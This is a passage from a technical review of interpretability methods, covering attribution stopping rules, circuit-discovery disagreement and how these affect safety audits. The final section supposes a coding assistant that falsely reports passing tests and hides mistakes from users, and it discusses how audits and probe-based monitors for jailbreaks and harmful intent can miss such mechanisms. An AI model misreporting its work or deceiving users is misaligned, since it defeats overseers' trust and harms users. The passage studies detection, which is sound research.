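| 20 | 0.874 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.944 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.985 | 0.8% |

With a 5% tolerance, the calculation stops at 50 steps. The formula uses the gradient at the end of each step. Using the gradient at the middle instead would cut the gap at ten steps from 23% to 1%. Because the same number of steps can leave such different gaps, a paper that reports its step count should report the gap too.

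The check covers only the total, and errors in individual scores can cancel out. Suppose a second feature has the same effect in the opposite direction, and both features rise from 0 to 1. The output doesn't change, and the scores after one step, 0.034 and −0.034, correctly add up to zero. But the true scores are 0.993 and −0.993. Comparing each score with the result of a much longer run would reveal the error. Sarpong and Commey include this comparison in a sample report, checking 200 steps against 2,000.

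### When to stop sampling Shapley values

To compute Shapley values, which come from game theory, the analyst switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The pixels of a 100-by-100 image can be switched in 10,000 factorial orders, and each order takes 10,000 runs of the model, so analysts usually average over a random sample of orders.

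Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give a small example that can show when to stop. X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome Y is X₃ plus noise. Each variable's score is its share of the variance in Y that the three variables explain together, calculated for a whole dataset, not for one input.

| Order | Change from X₁ | Change from X₂ | Change from X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
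| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |

The changes add up to 3 in every row, so the total is correct after one order, and the analyst can't use it to decide when to stop sampling. Analysts usually use the standard error instead, s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of a feature's changes and M is the number of sampled orders. For X₃, s is 0.90, so reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 320 orders, and halving that error takes four times as many.

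The analyst has to estimate s from the same sample, and the estimate can mislead when the sample is small. X₁ contributes nothing in four of the six orders, so there is about a 30% chance that it contributes nothing in any of the first three random orders. The estimated standard error is then also zero, and the score looks settled at the wrong value. Requiring a minimum number of orders makes this less likely. Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers report the number of samples, random seeds, variance estimates and, where feasible, convergence diagnostics, but their checklist doesn't set a tolerance.

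### Accurate answers to different questions

Two attribution methods can give different scores even when both have converged. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole line from baseline to input. The Shapley values are ½ each, because they average over both orders of switching the features to their input values, and whichever feature is switched second produces the whole change. Both sets of scores are exact and satisfy the completeness axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

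More samples also don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. X₁ adds nothing to a prediction of Y once X₃ is known, yet its exact Shapley value is 0.33. Someone choosing which variables to discard would do better with Zheng and Raskutti's alternative, which takes the smallest change over all orders instead of the average. Their score is 0 for X₁ and X₂, and 1 for X₃.

The baseline matters just as much. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition. But the formula multiplies each score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel in the input scores zero however many steps the analyst uses, even if the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. They cite work in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign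 of most scores.

Replacing features can also push a model towards one answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a model correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. With more samples, an attribution method that masks parts of the scan would measure this distortion more precisely. Sridhar and colleagues reduce the distortion by fitting a linear correction to the model's outputs, which improved the feature rankings on one of their tests. However, the resulting scores explain the corrected model, not exactly the original.

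### Top features or a share of the total

Once the scores are final, the analyst has to choose how many to show. If six features have scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, a fixed budget of the top three keeps 80% of the total. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring features until they account for 90% of the total keeps four features.

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) study both kinds of rule in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*. For the second kind, they take the absolute values of the scores, so that strong negative features count, and rescale them to add up to 1. They then keep the smallest number of top features whose scores together reach a share τ of the total.

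This number is unstable if the running total falls close to τ. Here four features reach exactly 90%. If another run scored the fourth feature at 0.099 and the fifth at 0.061, the rule would keep five. An 85% rule is safer because the running total jumps from 0.80 to 0.90, leaving a margin of 0.05 on each side. Conti and colleagues prove that the rule keeps the same number of features with probability at least 1 − ε if

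σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≤ ε × margin² / 2

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's score between runs, and k is the number of features the rule keeps when applied to the average scores. In the example, a standard deviation of about 0.004 for each of the four scores would be small enough for 95% reliability. The analyst can use this to choose a sampling tolerance, since scores need to be more precise when small changes in them could move the cut-off. It is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes that the scores vary independently and always add up to 1, which can't both be true unless they don't vary at all.

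Conti and colleagues also ran two popular methods repeatedly on 50 inputs from each of four datasets, with τ = 0.8. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of an input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. The table shows the number of inputs for which every run selected the same features as the average scores did.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
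| Heart disease | 11 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Mobile phones | 0 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Customer churn | 5 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The test is strict, since one different feature in one run counts as a failure. Even so, a LIME explanation from one run would be hard to rely on here. Using more samples per run made LIME more consistent on the diabetes data.

Consistency doesn't make an explanation right, either. In a separate test on Titanic passengers, Conti and colleagues checked whether a top-2 rule selected sex and ticket class, the features historians would expect to matter most. SHAP selected that pair on every run for 23 of 50 passengers and on no run for the other 27. The model may really have relied on something else for those 27, such as age. Because the researchers used the two rules in different experiments, their results don't show which is more stable.

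### The smallest set that preserves the prediction

A third approach is to report a set of features that is enough to produce the prediction. Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, define a set S as sufficient if

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z and x agree on S) ≥ δ

Here f is the predicted class, z is a random input, and δ is the required probability. The whole input always meets this requirement, so researchers look for small sets of features.

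Suppose the model in the six-feature example adds up the scores and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. Replacing a feature with its baseline value removes its score from the total. Suppose also that the first two features are duplicates, such as the same salary recorded in two columns.

| Rule | Features reported |
|---|---|
| Top 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 90% of the total | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Smallest sufficient set, if the duplicates always match | 1 alone, or 2 alone |
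| Smallest sufficient set, if each feature can change separately | 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 |

In the third row, fixing one salary column also fixes the other, so the total is at least 0.65. Replacing column 1 with its baseline leaves 0.60, and the model still answers "yes", though a reader who sees only column 1 might expect the answer to change. Redundant paths cause the same problem in circuits.

Anchors, a method from 2018, looks for sufficient sets in the form of rules. For a film review, a rule might be "if the text contains 'superb', the prediction is positive". According to the documentation for the software library Alibi, the user sets a minimum precision, which is the probability that other inputs satisfying the rule get the same prediction. The method then looks for the rule that applies to the largest share of inputs, known as its coverage. The tutorial *Anchors* gives 0.95 as a common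 precision threshold.

Anchors estimates precision by sampling, so a rule can meet the precision threshold by luck. If 20 sampled inputs all get the same prediction, the true precision could still be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). Establishing 95% precision at the same confidence takes 59 matches in a row.

### Proving that a set is sufficient

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, require proof that when the features in a set S are fixed, no change to the others within a given distance of the original input can alter the predicted class. The basic search starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. A feature stays free if a formal verifier proves that the prediction can't change; otherwise, the search fixes it again.

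As with Hadad and colleagues' verified circuits, nothing more can be removed after one pass, but the remaining set may not be the smallest sufficient one. In the six-feature example, if each feature can vary separately between its baseline and actual value, trying to remove the weakest features first leaves features 1 and 2, while starting with the strongest leaves features 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Verification is slow, so Bassan and colleagues first merge neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range for each class, and that range always contains the original network's output. The search then works as follows:

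1. Free a feature and calculate the ranges. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above the others, the remaining features are sufficient for the original network too.
2. If the ranges overlap, find an input that seems to change the prediction and try it on the original network.
3. If the original prediction changes, the feature has to stay fixed.
4. If it doesn't, the smaller network may be too crude. Split some of the merged neurons and try again.

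The researchers illustrate this with a toy network that has three inputs and predicts class 2.

| Inputs fixed | Hidden neurons merged | Class 1 range | Class 2 range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | All three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Sufficient |
| 3 | All three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Unclear |
| 3 | Two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Sufficient |

On small image classifiers, merging cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. The set of pixels is sufficient at every stage of the search, so users who stop early lose only minimality. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the new method reduced the explanation to an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, which is still a lot to read, while the basic search reduced it to 409.

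Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its feature sets were provably sufficient in only 25% of cases for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for everyday objects. Provable sufficiency is a stricter standard than Anchors is designed to meet, since a rule with 95% precision may fail on one input in 20. However, the proofs cover only inputs close to the original.

### Better scores for the same explanation

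Instead of proving sufficiency, researchers often score an explanation by deleting words and checking the model's confidence. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examined two such scores:

sufficiency = confidence on the explanation alone − confidence on the full text

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without the explanation

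Higher is better for both. If a model is 70% confident that a review is positive and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Hsia and colleagues always used the top 10% of words as the explanation. They then added a second model that classified each input as the complete text, the explanation alone, or the text with the explanation removed. The system returned the original model's prediction for complete texts, full confidence in the predicted class for explanations alone, and zero confidence in that class for texts with the explanation removed.

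On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one method's explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the best score without the trick, 0.38.

The experiment shows that both scores can depend on how a model handles incomplete text that it would never normally see. An analyst who adds words until comprehensiveness reaches a target could therefore stop at different points for two models that treat every complete review identically. Ordinary models don't contain a detector like the one in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that published scores are as inflated.

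### When a language model picks the top three

Language models can also list the features behind their own decisions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested such lists from five models, one of them at four reasoning settings. In one task, the models matched invented clients to financial advisers using 18 facts about each client. In the other, they rated the risk of prompts containing three or four kinds of risky text. In both, they had to name the three most influential features.

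The researchers scored each feature for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the decision changed when they altered or removed that feature. Sufficiency is how often the decision stayed the same when they kept that feature and masked or removed the others. They ran each test three times. The table shows how often an unlisted feature scored higher than the weakest of the three listed ones.

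| Task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adviser | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Rating a prompt | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The lists are better than these rates might suggest. There are 816 ways to choose three facts from 18, so if no scores tied, a random list would leave out a stronger feature 815 times out of 816. The comparison is also between the best of 15 unlisted facts and the worst of three listed ones, and with only three trials per score, some unlisted facts will score higher by chance. The rates are lower for prompts partly because few features were left to omit.

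Three wasn't a natural place to stop, though. Pawar and colleagues had GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, rank all 18 facts for 40 clients. Although average necessity fell from 0.36 at rank 3 to 0.21 at rank 4, in 55% of cases a fact below rank 3 scored higher than one of the top three. They also scored sufficiency one fact at a time, so the results don't show how often the three listed facts would have been enough together.

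## Whether the reported mechanism changes with the analyst's choices

Leaving a few edges or features out of an explanation does little harm if the conclusion stays the same. One analyst could stop at 200 edges and another at 2,000, and both could still report that the model computes the behaviour in its late layers. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran thousands of defensible analyses of one behaviour and compared their conclusions to test how often analysts would agree.

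### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task, formally called indirect object identification (IOI). The design comes from psychology, where researchers run a "multiverse" of reasonable analyses to see how much a finding depends on the choice of analysis. Mahale varied seven choices, took every option from published work, and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

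Six usable objectives for scoring edges (a seventh crashed), 22 combinations of ablation method and corrupted prompts, two prompt wordings and five random seeds gave 1,320 searches. Combining each search with four evaluation metrics and three thresholds gave 15,840 analyses.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document, among other things, "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale's main version specifies which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible statements.

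The passages that Mahale quotes from the Act don't mention circuits, and a provider could try to satisfy them in other ways. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a statement. Mahale measured disagreement as the probability that two of these analyses, picked at random, give different statements:

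F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses, and n_c is the number that gave statement c. If nine out of ten analyses agreed, F would be 1 − 72/90 = 0.20, the limit Mahale had set in advance for calling the evidence stable. The actual F was 0.732. With nine possible statements, it could not have been much above 0.89.

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. These statements contradict each other, although they describe the same model doing the same task. Mahale also tried a much vaguer statement, written for a person affected by a decision. It had only two possible versions, but still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

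### What the stopping rule contributes

The table shows how much disagreement remains if every analyst makes the same choice on one point and is free to differ on the rest.

| Choice that everyone shares | Options tried | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring edges | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
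| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Analysts who share a threshold can still end up with circuits of very different sizes. The circuits in this study had between 10 and 10,000 edges. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in size (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the threshold accounted for only 4.1%.

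Circuit size is in turn associated with where the analyst locates the behaviour. The next table, calculated from Mahale's counts, gives the share of circuits in each size class that locate the behaviour in each part of the network.

| Size class | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 16% | 9% | 74% |
| Moderate | 4% | 29% | 67% |
| Distributed | 84% | 2% | 13% |

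An analyst who stops with a small circuit will therefore usually report late layers, while one who stops with a large circuit will usually report early layers. If the statement names only the layers and not the size class, the disagreement falls to 57.3%. Comparing only circuits with the same number of edges lowers it further, to 27.1%. No single choice in the first table has nearly as large an effect.

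Even the 27.1% figure understates the disagreement among small circuits. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, so all the disagreement between equal-sized circuits occurs at 2,000 edges or fewer. In that range, about 45% of equal-sized pairs lead to different statements when the statement includes the size class.

The agreement among large circuits is not reassuring either. Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges also all produce the same statement. They touch every one of the model's 156 attention heads and MLPs, so we can learn little about what the search found from a statement about a circuit that large.

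Across all sizes, with size held equal, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits disagreed, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits, so the searches do find something. The advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits are more consistent, presumably because they touch nearly every part of the model.

The threshold also determines whether there is a circuit to report. No circuit passed in 52.3% of the analyses, and this rate depended heavily on the metric. It was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, and 63% to 78% for KL divergence, logit difference and sufficiency. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the circuits that passed, instead of the planned 25%.

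The 73.2% figure excludes the analyses that found no circuit, though an analyst who found none would probably loosen the threshold or try another metric. These results also show that the effects of the metric and the threshold can't be fully separated, so part of the metric's large effect in the first table is due to the stopping rule.

Mahale studied one model and one task, and used one author's way of turning circuits into statements. Moving the boundaries between the size classes changed the headline figure only slightly, to between 70% and 77%. Describing what the heads do, instead of where they are, might matter more, and could show either more agreement or less. Mahale had planned a smaller repeat on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

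### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found circuits with different edges, but they were largely interchangeable, so the mechanism seems to have stayed the same.

The researchers gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and it should continue with the target. The researchers varied how common the words were in the same task, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They ran ACDC three times on fresh samples for each condition and model, which produced 75 circuits.

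The researchers tried 11 values for ACDC's threshold on the mixed words and discarded any value if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. The circuit also had to retain at least 80% of the model's accuracy, have a KL divergence below 0.5 and fall within an expected range of sizes. A person then picked one of the remaining thresholds for each model.

The resulting circuits shared only some of their edges, with average Jaccard similarities between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model. Circuits for the same band were slightly more alike than circuits for different bands. Someone comparing only the edges could easily conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

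To test whether the edges found for only one band did specialised work, the researchers added them to the edges that all five conditions shared. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own, which suggests they were not very specialised. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three runs, so they seem to be mostly by-products of the search. A circuit from one run was also about as accurate on another run's test data as on its own.

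To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall an answer memorised in training, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that these two rules used different components, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

They also tested the stopping rule. Moving to the next threshold up or down typically changed a circuit's size by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, but changed how well it transferred between conditions by at most 5.5 percentage points. Size was still relevant in the largest model, where circuits found on rarer words achieved 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words achieved only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained more of the edges that the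 others needed.

### Whether the two results conflict

The table compares the two studies. The Pythia accuracy and agreement figures are for the four larger models, because the smallest one often failed the task even when intact.

| | Mahale | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing the right name | Copying a word from a repeated sequence |
| What varied | Seven analytic choices | Word frequency and the sample of words |
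| Circuit size | 10 to 10,000 edges | About 400 to 4,000 edges |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, depending on size | 80% to 97% |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 60% | 78% to 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.015 | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 across bands |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two circuits agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

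If two circuits are each right on 96% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 92% of prompts, but kappa will be zero.

Mahale anticipated the objection that the differing circuits might be interchangeable and cited the low kappa in response. This argument is weak, because the Pythia circuits from the same band also had a kappa near zero but transferred almost perfectly. Two circuits can fail on different prompts, which produces a low kappa, and still work the same way when they succeed.

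The studies differ more clearly in accuracy. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing if "right" means scoring the correct name above the wrong one, as is usual for this task. A third of Mahale's circuits had just ten edges. Such a circuit could pass on comprehensiveness because removing it harms the model, even if it can't perform the task on its own. The Pythia researchers chose their thresholds partly to exclude circuits like this.

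Small size alone doesn't explain the difference. The Pythia researchers repeated their main tests on a grammar task, where the circuits averaged only 30 to 386 edges, depending on the model. These circuits retained about 90% or more of the model's accuracy on average, and edges specific to one band still transferred at 94% to 99%.

The two results are therefore mostly compatible. With one method and a minimum level of performance, changing the words produced circuits with different edges but no clear difference in function. When the method varied and some circuits could barely do the task, the conclusions differed. Neither study tested whether accurate circuits found with different metrics and ablation methods were interchangeable. A direct test would run the Pythia transfer tests on the accurate circuits from Mahale's study.

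Interchangeable circuits would not solve the documentation problem either. Even if two circuits gave the same answers, one provider could file a statement about early layers and another a statement about late layers. Applying Mahale's program to the 75 Pythia circuits would show how often this happens.

### Several right answers, or too little data

Analysts can disagree because the data is noisy or because several explanations fit it equally well. More data should help with noise, but not with the second problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

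In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations of the same behavior in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for every way to read its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

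They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that "A or B" and "not both" are true, and the other checks that either "A without B" or "B without A" is true. They applied a strict causal test, which changes an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then checks that the outputs still agree. Both algorithms passed in the same network. Across the two, 159 ways of matching intermediate values to activations passed perfectly.

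As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. A language model also has to do many things with the same components, so it might have fewer alternatives per task than its size suggests, but nobody could check this by running the same kind of exhaustive search on one.

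Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Someone who states in a filing where in the network a behaviour happens is making a stronger claim. Non-identifiability undermines that claim, because other explanations that fit equally well may locate the behaviour elsewhere.

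In language models, the circuit found can vary with the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) created 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling, drawing from the original prompts with replacement so that some were repeated and others left out. They ran the circuit search on each dataset using EAP-IG. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard similarity between the circuits was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they used paraphrased prompts or new prompts from the same generator.

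Some of this variation comes from the model. Exact measurements of each edge's effect in GPT-2 small, taken one prompt at a time, often had a standard deviation across prompts close to half the mean. Approximating the effects with EAP added more variation, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Changing the settings could replace almost the whole circuit. On the Greater-Than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (a similarity of 0.086). The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so there was little basis for choosing between them on fidelity.

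These circuits were often poor imitations of the model. The bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on 44% of prompts on average. Better circuits might vary less. The researchers say the instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since noise and approximation error could explain some of the instability.

### Making conclusions less dependent on the analyst

One remedy is to set the threshold before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a favoured circuit. This works only if the explanation could fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a small bracket-matching transformer. The explanation was built from the network's own weights, so it was certain to meet the threshold for matching them. It also met two thresholds for predicting the effects of interventions, but the prediction method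 guaranteed a match with the measurements apart from rounding. The only demanding test measured how closely the network matched the ideal algorithm, and the error was 1.74 times the limit. McCann reports all of this, but a reader who saw only "three out of four passed" would think the evidence for the explanation was stronger than it is.

A threshold for success also needs a suitable control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether language models reuse a misleading hint when explaining an answer it caused. Eftekharizadeh fixed the tests and controls before looking at the test data. In the strongest case, altering a model's activations along a direction that encoded the hint had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect. With only the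 random control, the result would have counted as a success. Eftekharizadeh treats reuse as "not established" when a control fails, rather than taking the failure as proof that the model does not reuse the hint.

Even a strict threshold can mislead if it is applied to an average. Mahale predicted that the disagreement rate would be more than 10 percentage points higher for the statements than for the circuits' answers. Mahale reports an overall gap of 33 points, but gaps below 10 points at six of the ten circuit sizes.

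Another remedy is to repeat the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. Combining runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Repeated runs can require a lot of compute. The copying experiments took about 736 GPU-hours.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Larger circuits meet this threshold more easily. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a network's edges have an expected similarity of about 0.82, so an analyst could meet it by pruning very little. The threshold would be more informative with a size limit or a comparison with random circuits of the same size.

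Repeating an analysis also can't reveal the effect of a choice that stays the same in every run. In Mahale's study, different seeds selected different prompts, but fixing the seed lowered the disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points. An analyst who repeated one setup with new prompts could get the same statement every time, even if a colleague using another metric consistently got a different one.

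The direct remedy is to report results across settings, as CIRCUS does for the edges of attribution graphs. Mahale proposes that anyone filing a circuit-based statement should list the defensible settings, with a source for each, and run them all. The statement would be acceptable only if it held in a minimum share of the results, such as 80%, 90% or 95%, so a regulator wouldn't have to decide which setting is correct. The most common statement in Mahale's study held in 41.1% of the results and would fail at all three levels.

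Someone would still have to decide which settings are defensible, and a provider could raise the agreement by listing only a few similar ones. Requiring at least 5,000 edges would have produced unanimous agreement in Mahale's study, but random circuits of that size would have produced it too. Keeping only the most faithful circuit wouldn't solve the problem, because rankings based on small differences in faithfulness are often wrong. A stronger version of the protocol would first exclude circuits that can't perform the task, then compare the agreement among the rest with the agreement among random circuits of equal size.

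If the remaining circuits still differ, an analyst can report what they have in common. In the four larger Pythia models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. The edges that appeared in all five were concentrated in the kinds of heads that earlier researchers had linked to copying repeated text.

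## How stopping choices affect safety conclusions

Disagreement about which layers make GPT-2 small predict "Mary" does little harm. A similar disagreement would matter more if a developer were relying on an explanation of a powerful model to decide whether to release it. How complete the explanation has to be depends on what the developer wants to conclude: that a harmful mechanism is present, that it is the main cause of some behaviour, or that the model has no other harmful mechanism.

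### Presence, main cause and absence

Suppose an auditor gives a coding assistant 1,000 programming tasks. Its code fails the tests on all of them, but the assistant reports success on 200. The auditor finds an SAE latent that is active in most of these false reports. Ablating it cuts the false reports to 50, while ablating randomly chosen latents makes almost no difference.

This is good evidence that the network has a mechanism for false reporting and that the latent is part of it. The auditor may have studied only a small part of the network, but the rest is unlikely to overturn the finding.

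The auditor needs to look further before calling the latent the main cause. Ablating it prevented 150 of the 200 false reports, but ablating another latent might prevent 180. Backup components could also compensate for the ablation, making the latent look less important than it is.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that steering a single refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku raised accuracy on 129 multiple-choice questions from 48.1% to 93%, reducing the number of wrong answers from 67 to nine. Steering changes a model's activations along a chosen direction. The size of the effect suggests that refusal caused most of the errors, although strong enough steering can sometimes change an answer regardless of what caused it.

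It is much harder to show that a mechanism is absent. Suppose the coding assistant has a second mechanism, which makes it hide a mistake from the user in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. The table shows how several stopping rules would treat this mechanism. In the table, fidelity is the share of conversations in which the explanation correctly predicts whether the assistant deceives the user. Adding a mechanism lengthens the explanation by 20 bits.

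| Stopping rule | Effect on the second mechanism |
|---|---|
| Stop when the next addition improves fidelity by less than 0.02 | Left out, because it adds only 0.0001 |
| Stop after 1,000 conversations | 90.5% chance that it never appears |
| Shortest description of 10,000 conversations | Left out, because it saves only about 15 bits |
| Shortest description of 100,000 conversations | Included, because it saves about 147 bits |

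The first rule averages over conversations, so a rare mechanism hardly affects the average, however harmful it is. That is reasonable for describing the assistant's typical behaviour, but a claim that a mechanism is absent has to cover rare cases too. The auditor would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the second mechanism even once, and would still have to notice the deception when it happened.

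### What a dictionary can miss

An auditor who finds no latent for deception may have searched a dictionary too small to contain one. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that a concept's frequency in the data predicts whether a dictionary of a given size has a latent for it. Limiting the number of latents therefore also limits which mechanisms an audit can find. The choice of data matters too, because a concept common in conversations with users may be rare in web text.

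Overall fidelity is a poor indicator of such gaps. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the model's prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

Average label scores can hide gaps too. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an extreme case in which nearly all of an SAE's latents represent particular pairs of words, while a small remainder do almost all the reconstruction. The word-pair latents are easy to label, so the average score is very high even though the latents that do most of the reconstruction are unintelligible.

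Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires. That average would expose the problem in their example, but it gives almost no weight to a latent that fires once in a million tokens, which could be the one a safety auditor needs to understand.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues then tested whether SAEs could help with a practical safety task, detecting prompts in which the user intends harm. They compared two kinds of classifier on Google's Gemma 2 9B. One used between one and 50 SAE latents. The other, a linear probe, used labelled examples to learn a weight for every number in the model's activation at one layer.

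The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous tasks that had not appeared in training.

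The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using one latent couldn't separate even the training examples well. With about 20 latents, the classifier fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

An auditor limited to one latent could therefore conclude that the model had no clear representation of harmful intent. Another auditor could stop at 20 latents, test them only on familiar prompts, and conclude that they had captured the concept. The linear probe shows that the information was in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

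The researchers varied the number of latents and tried SAEs with different L0s and two ways of selecting latents, which gave similar results. They also suspected that the original SAEs had seen too few real chat responses. Further training on such responses closed about half the gap with the linear probe.

Researchers trained linear probes on the reconstructions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), instead of on the original activations, to see what the SAEs were losing. The table shows how much the probes' performance fell.

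| SAE | Loss on familiar kinds of prompt | Loss on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat responses | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction error evidently contained information about harmful intent that hardly mattered on familiar prompts. Under a fidelity threshold that allowed a loss of up to 0.01, both SAEs would have passed on the familiar prompts and failed on the unfamiliar ones. A safety monitor needs to work on new jailbreaks, so the choice of test data matters at least as much as the threshold.

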